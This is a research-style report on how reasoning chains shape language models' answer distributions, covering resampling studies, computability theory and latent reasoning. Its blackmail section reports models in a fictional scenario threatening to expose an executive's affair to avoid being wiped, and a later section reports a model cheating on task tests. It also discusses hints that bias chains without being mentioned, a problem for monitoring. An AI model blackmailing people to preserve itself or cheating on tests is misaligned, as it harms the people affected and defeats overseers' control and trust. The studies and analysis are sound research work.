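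In one example, the question depended on identifying an American actress born on a particular date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of another actress's name. Nearly all later continuations ended in Mia Sara. The model's confidence was about 40% at the first token of the response and about 100% at the last.

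A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a task about joining the last letters of names. The figure was 43% on MMLU, 27% on GSM8K and zero on a coin-flip task. Some of the changes occurred at ordinary tokens such as an opening parenthesis.

Small jumps in such curves may be only sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated nearly 1.8 billion tokens to analyse two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of continuations at each position, the curves became smooth apart from a few sharp forks, and the remaining noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as expected for independent runs. The change in the Tunney example is far too large to be noise, but a curve from 20 or 30 continuations will have many bumps that are only noise.

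Sampling noise can also make the leading answer appear to change when it hasn't. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues classify wrong chains by whether the correct answer never led, led at first and then lost the lead, or took the lead temporarily. They estimate the probabilities at each position from sampled continuations. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one will be ahead in about a quarter of samples of 16 continuations, so with samples that small, some apparent switches between closely matched answers would be due to chance.

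Where the curves are smooth, pooling neighbouring positions saves samples. *Forking Fast* first detects the likely forks, then pools only between them. With 30 continuations per alternative token at every fourth position, pooling was equivalent to drawing about 3.3 times as many samples. However, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks, and their 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. Near forks, sampling every 16 tokens instead of every 4 raised the average error from 0.067 to 0.159 in total variation distance, so it effectively missed the fork.

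### The effect of a single sentence

The simplest measure of a sentence's importance is the difference between the answer distributions before and after it. But if the model would nearly always have written something equivalent, resampling produces a paraphrase of the original sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore discard continuations whose first new sentence is too similar to the original. They define the sentence's counterfactual importance as the KL divergence between the answer distributions after the remaining replacements and after the original sentence.

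A model may still drop an idea at one point and write it three sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly. They regenerate the chain from the target sentence and search the new text for the closest match to that sentence. If the match is similar enough, they regenerate from there, and they repeat this until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. A second measure, importance++, compares the answers from chains that contain the original sentence with the answers from chains where its content never reappears.

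*Thought Branches* argues that a single chain is inadequate evidence about a reasoning model's computation, because the model defines a distribution over many chains. A sentence may appear just before a decision without having affected it, and reading the chain more carefully won't show what would have happened without it. Macar and colleagues test this idea in three settings.

### Blackmail

The first is a fictional scenario adapted from earlier work by Lynch and colleagues. An AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe the assistant and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their chains often contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which make self-preservation look like the motive.

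Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models and drew 100 continuations at every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Counterfactual importance was similar for all kinds of sentence. With importance++, sentences that proposed a plan had more influence, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 and were also the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds.

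For a yes/no outcome near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 is a change of about 3 percentage points. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements look more like rationalisations than causes. They call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation matters to the models.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. Two samples of 100 runs from the same distribution typically differ by at least 0.01 on this measure if the outcome varies much. The reported values are lower, so the outcome may have been nearly fixed at many of these positions, leaving little for any sentence to change. This is plausible because all the chains were selected for ending in blackmail. The high score for plans is also partly built into the measure. A sentence that proposes to threaten Kyle is already close to the outcome being counted, so removing every such sentence removes much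 of what leads directly to it.

A related experiment tested ways of steering the models away from blackmail. Inserting a sentence of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on average when the sentence was handwritten or came from another model or another chain. Sentences with the same kind of meaning that were resampled from the model at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A sentence that the model would almost never write has almost no weight in the averaging identity, so its effect is a poor guide to ordinary chains. But the advantage of resampled sentences may depend on the task. In blackmail chains, the model ignored 11% of resampled sentences and about 25% of handwritten ones. On mathematics problems, it ignored 32% of resampled sentences and 9% of handwritten ones.

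### Hints

The second setting concerns influences that the chain never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each of these, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

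They then removed the hint from the prompt, cut the chain off after each sentence, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence accounting for most of it. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in hinted chains, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider.

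Macar and colleagues describe this as "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small choices. Other researchers have argued that the model decides on the hinted answer first and then invents reasons for it. The difference matters to people who monitor chains for deception, because a nudged chain may not contain a single lie.

The averaging identity doesn't apply to these curves, because the model wrote the chains with the hint and continued them without it. An upward drift therefore isn't an error. But Macar and colleagues chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, so the curves had to rise whatever the hint did. The evidence for nudging is the gradual shape of the rise, which still needs to be compared with curves from chains that reached the same wrong answers without any hint, since those might be equally gradual.

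### Résumés

For the third setting, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, averaging 46% "yes". They changed the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, but drew only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences from different chains and calculated how much the rate of "yes" changed after each group.

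Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate the most, by up to 7.5 points, perhaps because an interview is a lower bar than a job offer. The largest decrease, 5.9 points, followed a remark that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, since the earlier text had already determined the answer.

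The smaller effects are doubtful. Macar and colleagues write that calling a candidate overqualified strongly encouraged a "no", yet in their detailed results "So maybe he's overqualified" has a small positive effect for four of the eight résumés. The effect of "Okay, let's see", which contains no information, ranges from −1.6 to +2.0 points. If a group contains 2,000 sentences, one from every chain for a résumé, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so effects of this size could easily be chance.

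The study also offers an explanation for demographic differences in the decisions. Sentences that raised the rate of "yes" tended to appear more often with one group of names, and sentences that lowered it with another, though the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the average difference in decisions between Black women and White men. The chains almost never mention race or gender, so reading any single chain would not have revealed the pattern.

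### Using repeated endings to weight a vote

Resampling can also help choose an answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the value of a prefix as the expected score of the completions drawn from it. A search procedure can estimate this value by sampling. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version without scoring. They cut each chain after 75% of its tokens, regenerate the rest once, and give an answer more weight in the vote if the regenerated chain reaches it again.

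All five models repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones on all four benchmarks. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66% of its correct answers and 22% of its wrong ones. The gap was smallest for Nemotron2-9B on the same questions, at 45% and 37.5%. Wrong answers can also be stable, as on AIME 2025, where GPT-OSS-120B repeated 62% of them.

Part of the gap is expected, because a common answer is likely to recur even in a completely new run. A comparison that accounts for token use is more convincing. The weighted vote used 4.6 times fewer tokens in the median case, and up to 21 times fewer, to reach the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off.

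The averaging identity suggests where this gain comes from. If we always cut at the same position, the old and new endings are two independent draws from p_t, and the chance that both give answer a is the average of p_t(a)² over prefixes. For example, suppose 30% of prefixes always lead to the correct answer. Each of the others leads to the same wrong answer with probability 4/7, and otherwise to wrong answers that are all different. The main wrong answer then appears in 40% of single runs and the correct answer in 30%, but both endings give the correct answer in 30% of pairs and the main wrong answer in 23%. A large vote therefore returns the correct answer if a repeated answer counts eight times as much as a single one, which is the strongest weighting that Iwase and colleagues tried.

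Iwase and colleagues also prove that, for questions with only two possible answers, the weighted vote can succeed even when most single runs are wrong, if the correct answer comes back more often than the wrong one. But this condition can't hold when most runs are wrong and the cut is at a fixed position. With a fixed cut, changes from correct to wrong are exactly as common as the reverse, so the rarer answer must change in at least as large a share of its runs. Their method avoids this restriction because its cut depends on the original chain's length. Still, the main benefit probably comes from questions with several wrong answers, as in the example.

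### Limits of resampling

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute. A typical chain in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. If the average continuation is half as long as the chain, 100 continuations per sentence take about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues recommend the method for offline analysis rather than live monitoring. Résumé-style sampling, with many chains and one continuation per sentence, takes much less compute per chain, but it can only measure the average effect of a kind of sentence. All of these methods require the text of the chain and a way to continue from it, so customers can't apply them to hosted services that hide the chain.

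Importance scores depend on which sentences count as similar. *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* both convert sentences to vectors, though with different models, and count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below the median in their data. About half of the replacements will count as different even if nearly all of them are paraphrases. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable when fewer than about 10 replacements count as different. This happens most with calculations, where the previous text largely determines the next sentence.

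A more basic limit is that resampling measures only the effects of text. A self-preservation sentence may have no effect because the model doesn't act on self-preservation, or because the prompt has already produced that motive inside the network, so writing it down adds nothing. The answer distributions would be the same in both cases.

Bogdan and colleagues tried to connect the two levels by examining attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens. Some of the model's attention components focus on a few sentences in a chain, often plans and expressions of doubt. Sentences that received more of this attention also tended to have more influence on later sentences, as measured by resampling, but the average correlation was only 0.22. When they blocked attention to one sentence at a time, the effects on later sentences correlated at 0.20 with the resampling results. Some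 of the mismatch is noise, and some is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones. Blocking also puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The attention results therefore give some support to the resampling results, but they don't identify the computation that produced them.

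## Deciding which function the model computes

To look inside a model for the computation behind its answers, a researcher first has to know which function the model computes. A function gives one output for each input, but a sampled model can answer the same question differently on every run. The probabilities stay the same from run to run, so the function's output has to be a distribution. That leaves three candidates for the function that a fixed set of weights computes.

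| Candidate | Input | Output | Toy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token function | Any text | Probabilities of the next token | 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the three openings, then 1 for one token at every later step |
| Transcript function | A question | Probabilities of whole transcripts | 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Answer function | A question | Probabilities of final answers | 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B |

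### The case for each candidate

The network evaluates the next-token function directly. Each pass through the weights takes a text and returns probabilities for the next token, and other software chooses a token and adds it to the text. The function also covers texts that the model would never write, such as a chain that a researcher has edited, and evaluating it doesn't require summing over an impossibly large number of chains.

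But the next-token function doesn't directly give the probability of each answer. To find out how often the toy model answers B, we have to multiply the next-token probabilities along each chain that ends in B and add up the results, which means computing the answer function. The next-token function also rules out most comparisons between models, because two models with different token vocabularies can't share one, even if they give the same answers to every question with the same probabilities.

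The transcript function makes most sense when the chain is part of the product, as when a student wants a worked solution or a mathematician wants a proof. The function also records which chains go with which answers, so it distinguishes a correct answer after a sound argument from a correct answer after a blunder. But it counts two transcripts as different outputs even if they differ only by a comma. Two runs on a hard question almost never produce the same text, so they almost always count as different outputs, even if the model answers B every time.

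The answer function fits the way people ask questions. If someone asks for a number, we judge the number as right or wrong, and a user who acts on the response uses only the number. The answer function also lets us compare a language model with a calculator or a person. The main objection is that it seems to depend on too much besides the weights.

### What the weights leave open

A complete table of next-token probabilities, together with the decoding settings and an answer rule, determines the answer distribution, but many tables give the same distribution. In the toy question, any split of B's probability between chains 2 and 3 leaves the answer distribution unchanged. If chain 2 gets none of that probability, the model never starts that chain, so the table's entries after the chain's opening can take any values.

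The answer function therefore contains less information than the next-token function, and defining it requires more choices. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 makes A the modal answer to the toy question without changing the weights. Counting 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer can also change the modal answer. If editing an extraction script changes the function, a critic could fairly say that the function is a property of the script rather than the model.

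One reply is that the next-token function also depends on conventions. The network's last layer produces a score for each token, and a chosen function converts the scores into probabilities. Most models use softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead uses sparsemax, which picks the probability distribution closest to the scores and can set some tokens to exactly zero. If the three openings of the toy question had scores of 2, 0 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, while sparsemax would give 1, 0 and 0. Answer B would have a probability of 0.21 under softmax and be impossible under sparsemax.

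The number format and hardware matter too, because rounding errors shift the token probabilities slightly, as in the near-tie that Yuan and colleagues reported.

This reply shows that every level involves conventions, but not that all levels are equally conventional. Developers train a model with softmax, which is a good reason to use softmax to interpret its scores, but training doesn't settle whether 0.5 is an acceptable way to write 1/2. The answer function also depends on every convention of the next-token function, plus its own. It is more accurate to attribute it to the system of weights, settings and answer rule than to the weights alone.

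*The Indeterminacy of Computation*, by the philosophers Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, describes the same problem in a much simpler device, an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output voltage is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for "true", but OR if low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Nothing inside the gate gives a reason to prefer one assignment of voltages to truth values over the other.

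Fresco and colleagues call the list of a system's physical inputs and outputs its grounding function, and they allow a system to have several at different levels of detail. They treat the choice of one as a scientific hypothesis, subject to the usual standards of evidence. If people could choose freely, any object would compute every computable function. When the gate's own behaviour fits both AND and OR, they recommend looking at its surroundings, such as the parts that use its output.

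The same advice applies to answer rules. A rule that swapped the letters A and B on a multiple-choice question would count some wrong answers as correct. We reject this rule because the prompt, which is part of the model's surroundings, assigns each letter to an option.

AND and OR are conflicting interpretations of the gate's table, because they give different results for the same inputs. A language model's next-token, transcript and answer functions don't conflict, because each can be calculated from the more detailed ones once the conventions are in place. The model computes all three, so someone who reports a result only has to name the one they mean. A conflict does arise when we want a single answer to each question instead of a distribution.

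### One output from a random machine

Computer scientists faced this question in the 1970s. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a probabilistic Turing machine can also toss coins. Gill (1977), in *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines*, defined the function f that such a machine computes by taking f(x) to be the output that occurs with probability greater than 1/2 on input x. If no output does, f(x) is undefined.

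At temperature 1, the toy model gives B with probability 0.6, so f(x) = B. Under greedy decoding, or at a temperature of 0.25, A has the majority and f(x) = A. Gill's criterion gives a definite function only once the decoding settings are fixed.

Now suppose another question has these answer probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 |
| C | 0.25 |

Under Gill's criterion the model computes nothing here, although a vote over many samples would return A. Real models often face such questions. In Bay and Yearick's log of a small model's answers, for example, many correct answers won the vote without a majority.

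In theory, filling these gaps by using the modal answer instead of the majority answer changes what machines can compute. Gill showed that under his majority definition, coin tosses don't let a machine compute any new functions. An ordinary program can work through all possible sequences of tosses, keep a running total of the probability of each output, and stop as soon as one total passes 1/2, since no other output can then overtake it.

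The modal answer has no such stopping point. Consider a machine that receives a program P and tosses three coins. On three of the eight outcomes it prints "no". On the other five it runs P, and prints "yes" if P ever stops. If P stops, the modal output is "yes", with probability 5/8. If P runs forever, the modal output is "no", with probability 3/8. A program that could always compute the modal output could therefore determine, for every P, whether P stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Under Gill's criterion the function is "yes" when P stops and has no value otherwise, and an ordinary program can compute that by running P.

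A token budget removes this difficulty, because every run then ends and the number of possible transcripts is finite. For a real model, choosing between the majority and the mode is a practical decision about how to treat questions where no answer has a majority. Leaving the function undefined on such a question seems right when the two leading answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, but too strict when the correct answer has 0.45 and a hundred different mistakes share the rest.

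In *Probabilistic Recursion Theory and Implicit Computational Complexity*, Dal Lago, Zuppiroli and Gabbrielli (2014) treat a probabilistic algorithm as computing a function from inputs to distributions, rather than choosing a single output. The probabilities in a distribution may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the machine never stops. This matches the treatment of unfinished chains as a separate outcome.

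They also define how to run one random function after another. If g produces an intermediate result z from x, and h produces y from z, then

probability of y given x = Σ_z g(x)(z) · h(z)(y)

where g(x)(z) is the probability that g gives z for input x, and h(z)(y) is the probability that h gives y for input z. This is the sum over chains from the start of this report, with z as the chain, if we count the question as part of the text that h receives.

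The rule gives a good reason to prefer distributions, because majority answers don't combine this way. Suppose one call to a model writes a plan and another call answers from it. The model writes plan 1 with probability 0.6 and plan 2 with probability 0.4. Given plan 1, it answers B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Given plan 2, it always answers A. Someone who knew only the majority output of each call would predict plan 1 and then B, but the whole system answers A with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

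It therefore makes sense to treat the distribution as what the model computes and Gill's function as one summary of it. The summary is fine for a final answer, but it loses information that we need if another step uses the output.

### Chains and probabilistic Turing machines

Nowak and colleagues use the same idea to work out what language models with chains of thought can compute in principle. Earlier work had shown that transformers with room for intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine. Nowak and colleagues object that those Turing machines accept or reject strings, while language models assign probabilities to them. The proper comparison is with probabilistic Turing machines, which also define a distribution over the strings they write.

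The comparison requires removing the chain. In this setup, every symbol that the model writes has two parts, an output symbol and a work symbol, and either part may be empty. A very simple device reads the text once from left to right and keeps only the output symbols, so texts that differ only in their work symbols become identical. The probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that reduce to it.

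The work symbols can also record the model's earlier random choices. Suppose a machine with a finite number of internal states moves between them at random, writing a symbol at each move. Different paths through the states can produce the same string, so the string's probability is a sum over those paths. A recurrent network (an older type of language model) with fixed numerical precision can't match every machine of this kind if it writes only the output, because the text so far may not determine which state the machine is in. If the network also writes down each state it draws, it can read that state at the next step and continue along the same path. Nowak and colleagues prove that recurrent networks with chains can match all such machines.

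With unbounded precision, the result extends to probabilistic Turing machines. The model writes the machine's state, the symbol it put on its tape and the direction it moved, and can compute the next step's probabilities from this record. For every distribution that a probabilistic Turing machine can define, there is a recurrent network with chain of thought that defines the same one, and also a transformer. The converse also holds, so the families of distributions are the same.

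The proof depends on several idealisations:

- Numbers can have as many digits as necessary. In the transformer construction, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and in the recurrent network it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Real models store numbers in a fixed format, often 16 bits.
- Chains can be arbitrarily long, whereas real models have a token limit.
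- The transformer uses hard attention, which reads only the positions with the highest score, and leaves out layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales values inside the network.
- The chain and the output use different symbols. Nowak and colleagues make this assumption for convenience and show that they could do without it.
- The weights only have to exist. The proof gives no way to train a model to have them.

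The theorem supports comparing models after removing their chains of thought, because two systems can work in different ways and still define the same distribution over outputs. It doesn't identify the function a particular model computes, which we still have to find out from the model's behaviour. If for every probabilistic Turing machine there is a transformer that matches it, then knowing that a model is a transformer rules out none of the distributions those machines can define.

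### An error or a correct draw?

Behaviour can't fully settle which function a model computes either. Verheggen summarises the philosopher Saul Kripke's famous puzzle about this in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose I have only ever added numbers below 57, and I now say that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" I have always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Everything I have calculated so far fits both functions, so my past answers don't show whether I should now say 125 or 5.

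Kripke extended the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript, with "nultiplication" as the rival to multiplication. Nultiplication gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit, and zero otherwise. No physical machine will reach the limit, so the behaviour of a machine that seems to multiply fits both functions.

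When we say that the machine would give the true product if it never broke down, we already assume that we know what it was supposed to do. Burgess explains that a malfunction is a relation between a machine and a program we take it to implement, rather than a physical property of the machine by itself. The same event can be a fault relative to one program and correct relative to another.

A language model is in one respect easier to deal with than the person in the puzzle, because its weights and settings fix the probability of every answer, even to questions nobody has asked yet, and we can run it on those questions. We can learn more about what the model does this way, but not about what it is supposed to do. If its answers to very long sums are usually wrong, we can't tell from more runs whether it is adding badly or computing some other function well.

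A run of the toy question ends in A with probability 0.4 and in B with probability 0.6. When a run ends in A, whether that answer is an error depends on which function we take the model to compute.

| What we take the model to implement | A run that ends in A |
|---|---|
| The sampling rule: write each chain with its stated probability | A correct draw |
| Gill's function, which is B here | An error |
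| The task, if B is the right answer | An error |
| The task, if A is the right answer | Correct, and runs that end in B are the errors |

The sampling rule can fail too. If a software bug made the sampler choose chain 1 in half of all runs, only the distribution of answers would be wrong. No single run would reveal the bug, because A is a legitimate draw.

For some tasks, the distribution is also what the user wants. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) trained models to generate every valid colouring of a graph with equal probability, where a colouring is valid if connected points have different colours. An unusual colouring is correct as long as it is valid, but a model that produces one colouring far more often than the others has failed, even though its most common answer is valid. Voting over the model's answers would make it worse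 at this task because the vote would favour the most common colouring.

The designer's intentions usually settle which function an ordinary machine computes. People build calculators to calculate, so we readily call it a malfunction when one multiplies incorrectly. Burgess notes that we overlook the question of which function machines compute because the ones we talk about were designed by people.

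Language models also had designers, but training gives them more than one target. Developers first train a model to predict text. If 40% of the authors in its training data would have written A, then a probability of 0.4 is right. Developers may later reward the model for correct answers, and any probability on a wrong answer is then a shortcoming, including the 0.4 if A is wrong. The later standard is clearly the relevant one for someone who asks a maths question, but that is because of the user's purpose, not the model's weights.

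### Does the modal answer show what the model can do?

One proposal is to define the function a model computes by its modal answer to each question and count every other answer as an error. This would let us tell errors from competence without an answer key. It doesn't presuppose what the function is, since we can find the modal answer by sampling.

The proposal works when errors are rare and scattered. If a model answers 47 + 38 with 85 in 95% of runs and with various other numbers in the rest, it is natural to say that the model can add but sometimes makes mistakes.

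But suppose the model fails to carry the 1 in 70% of runs, making 75 the modal answer. The 30% of runs that end in 85 then count as mistakes. If this happened across many sums, we would conclude that the model computes "addition without carrying". Wherever some samples are correct but the vote is wrong, the proposal would treat the correct samples as mistakes. The modal ceiling discussed earlier measures how often this happens on a benchmark.

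Measuring the mode under better conditions does not fix the proposal, because we have to assume which function the model computes to decide which conditions are better. With a larger token budget, the model might check its work, making 85 the modal answer. A lower temperature might make 75 even more common. If we take the longer runs to show the model's real competence, it is because we already think the model should be adding. Kripke made the same objection to talk of what a machine would do under ideal conditions.

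The full distribution gives more information than the mode, but it still doesn't determine which function the model computes. For example, "the model adds and forgets to carry 70% of the time" and "the model adds without carrying and carries by mistake 30% of the time" predict the same probabilities for every sum.

Comparing a model's answers with its modal answer separates typical answers from unusual ones, which is useful for finding noise. To judge whether an answer is correct, we need a standard from outside the model, such as an answer key or the purpose of the task. We can use such a standard as long as we don't claim to have found it in the weights.

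### When the outcome isn't enough

Agreeing on a standard for the outcome may still not settle the result. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

The scoring can matter a lot. For example, suppose a model passes a task's tests honestly in 40% of runs, passes them by cheating in 30%, and fails in the other 30%.

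| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% |
| Leave out | 57% |
| Count as successes | 70% |

The time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. This task is beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, and within it under the other two treatments. If many long tasks behave this way, the estimate can change greatly even though the recorded outcomes stay the same.

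The distribution of passes and failures isn't enough to choose between these treatments, because honest and dishonest passes look the same in it. Someone has to examine what happened during the run. The definition of the answer distribution allows for this, since the answer rule applies to the whole transcript and could return "passed by cheating" as a separate result. But applying such a rule requires access to the chain and the actions.

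The distribution of final answers leaves out other things that may matter:

- It doesn't show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound, or which parts of the chain affected the answer.
- It doesn't include the number of tokens that the model used. A model that needs 500 tokens and one that needs 50,000 can have the same answer distribution.
- It covers one question at a time. When a user asks two questions in the same conversation, the second answer depends on the transcript of the first, so the separate distributions don't give the chance that the model contradicts itself.

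### Models that reason without text

The chain described so far is text that the sampler draws token by token. Latent-reasoning models replace some or all of that text with lists of numbers inside the network. In Coconut, a well-known example, the network's internal state at one step becomes the input to the next without being turned into a word. After a set number of steps, the model goes back to writing ordinary tokens and gives its answer (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*).

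According to Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Coconut and two similar models, CODI and PCCoT, produce a single thought for each question, with no randomness. If t(x) is that thought, the sum over chains has only one term:

m(a | x) = p(a | x, t(x))

The answer can still vary, because the model may sample the answer's tokens, but we don't need to sample thoughts to estimate the distribution. For a short answer with one accepted spelling, we can compute the thought once, multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and get m(a | x) exactly. The transcript function and the answer function are nearly the same, since the answer is the only text left and the answer rule only has to group different ways of writing it.

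Repeated sampling is of little use with these models. Ouali and colleagues had to add random noise to get different thoughts. With 16 samples per GSM8K question, the chance that at least one was right was only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a single greedy answer, and majority voting was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate than the greedy answer. Strictly speaking, these figures don't describe the original models, because adding noise creates a new system with its own answer distribution.

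Their own model, FLaRe, starts from random noise and refines it into a thought over several steps, so different noise can lead to different thoughts. Computing the probability of a final answer again requires summing over thoughts, but the sum becomes an integral because the thoughts are continuous. After the first stage of training, drawing 16 samples raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 16.6 points, and voting added 3.3.

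These gains come from a separate decoder that turns each thought into a written chain with an answer. In normal use, FLaRe reads the answer directly from the thought. On GSM8K, the fully trained model's accuracy was 59.1% with the direct reading and 62.6% with the decoder. The thoughts were the same in both cases, so the answer function also depends on whether we count the decoder as part of the system.

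A latent thought may also have no influence on the answer. Aswal and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, following links through a graph and solving GSM8K arithmetic problems, then removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Graph task, with and without thoughts | Arithmetic, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0, 97.8 | 35.7, 7.7 |
| Coconut, with training stages mixed | 96.0, 91.8 | 30.8, 39.1 |
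| CODI | 80.0, 80.0 | 41.8, 25.6 |

On the graph task, removing the thoughts barely changed the accuracy of standard Coconut and CODI. On arithmetic, it greatly reduced the accuracy of both, but the version of Coconut with mixed training stages was more accurate without its thoughts. The graph results show that a model can have a reasoning stage and hardly depend on it, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that the answer distributions were the same.

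It is also hard to tell from the thoughts what the model is doing. Other researchers had found patterns in them that looked like a search through the graph or the intermediate results of a calculation. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in comparison models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them. They conclude that such patterns alone don't establish how a model reasons, and that researchers also need matched comparisons and experiments that change the thoughts.

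In theory, removing randomness from the reasoning can reduce what a model is able to compute. A model that samples its chain can carry out a randomised algorithm, for example by trying random cases and counting how many satisfy a condition. Xu and Sato prove that models with sampled chains can solve some approximate counting and sampling problems that models with deterministic latent thoughts cannot, when the number of steps for both grows only polynomially with problem size. The proof assumes that some of these problems have an efficient randomised method but no efficient deterministic one. Most of the field's standard results do not settle whether this is true.

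Deterministic thoughts have an advantage in speed. On a task that required combining 64 operations in order, a latent model reached 100% accuracy with 6 passes through its network, while a model with a written chain had 0.8% accuracy after 16 steps and 100% after 32. The limit on counting and sampling doesn't apply to every latent model. Xu and Sato assume that all the randomness comes from the output tokens, which isn't true of FLaRe because it draws random noise before it starts to think.
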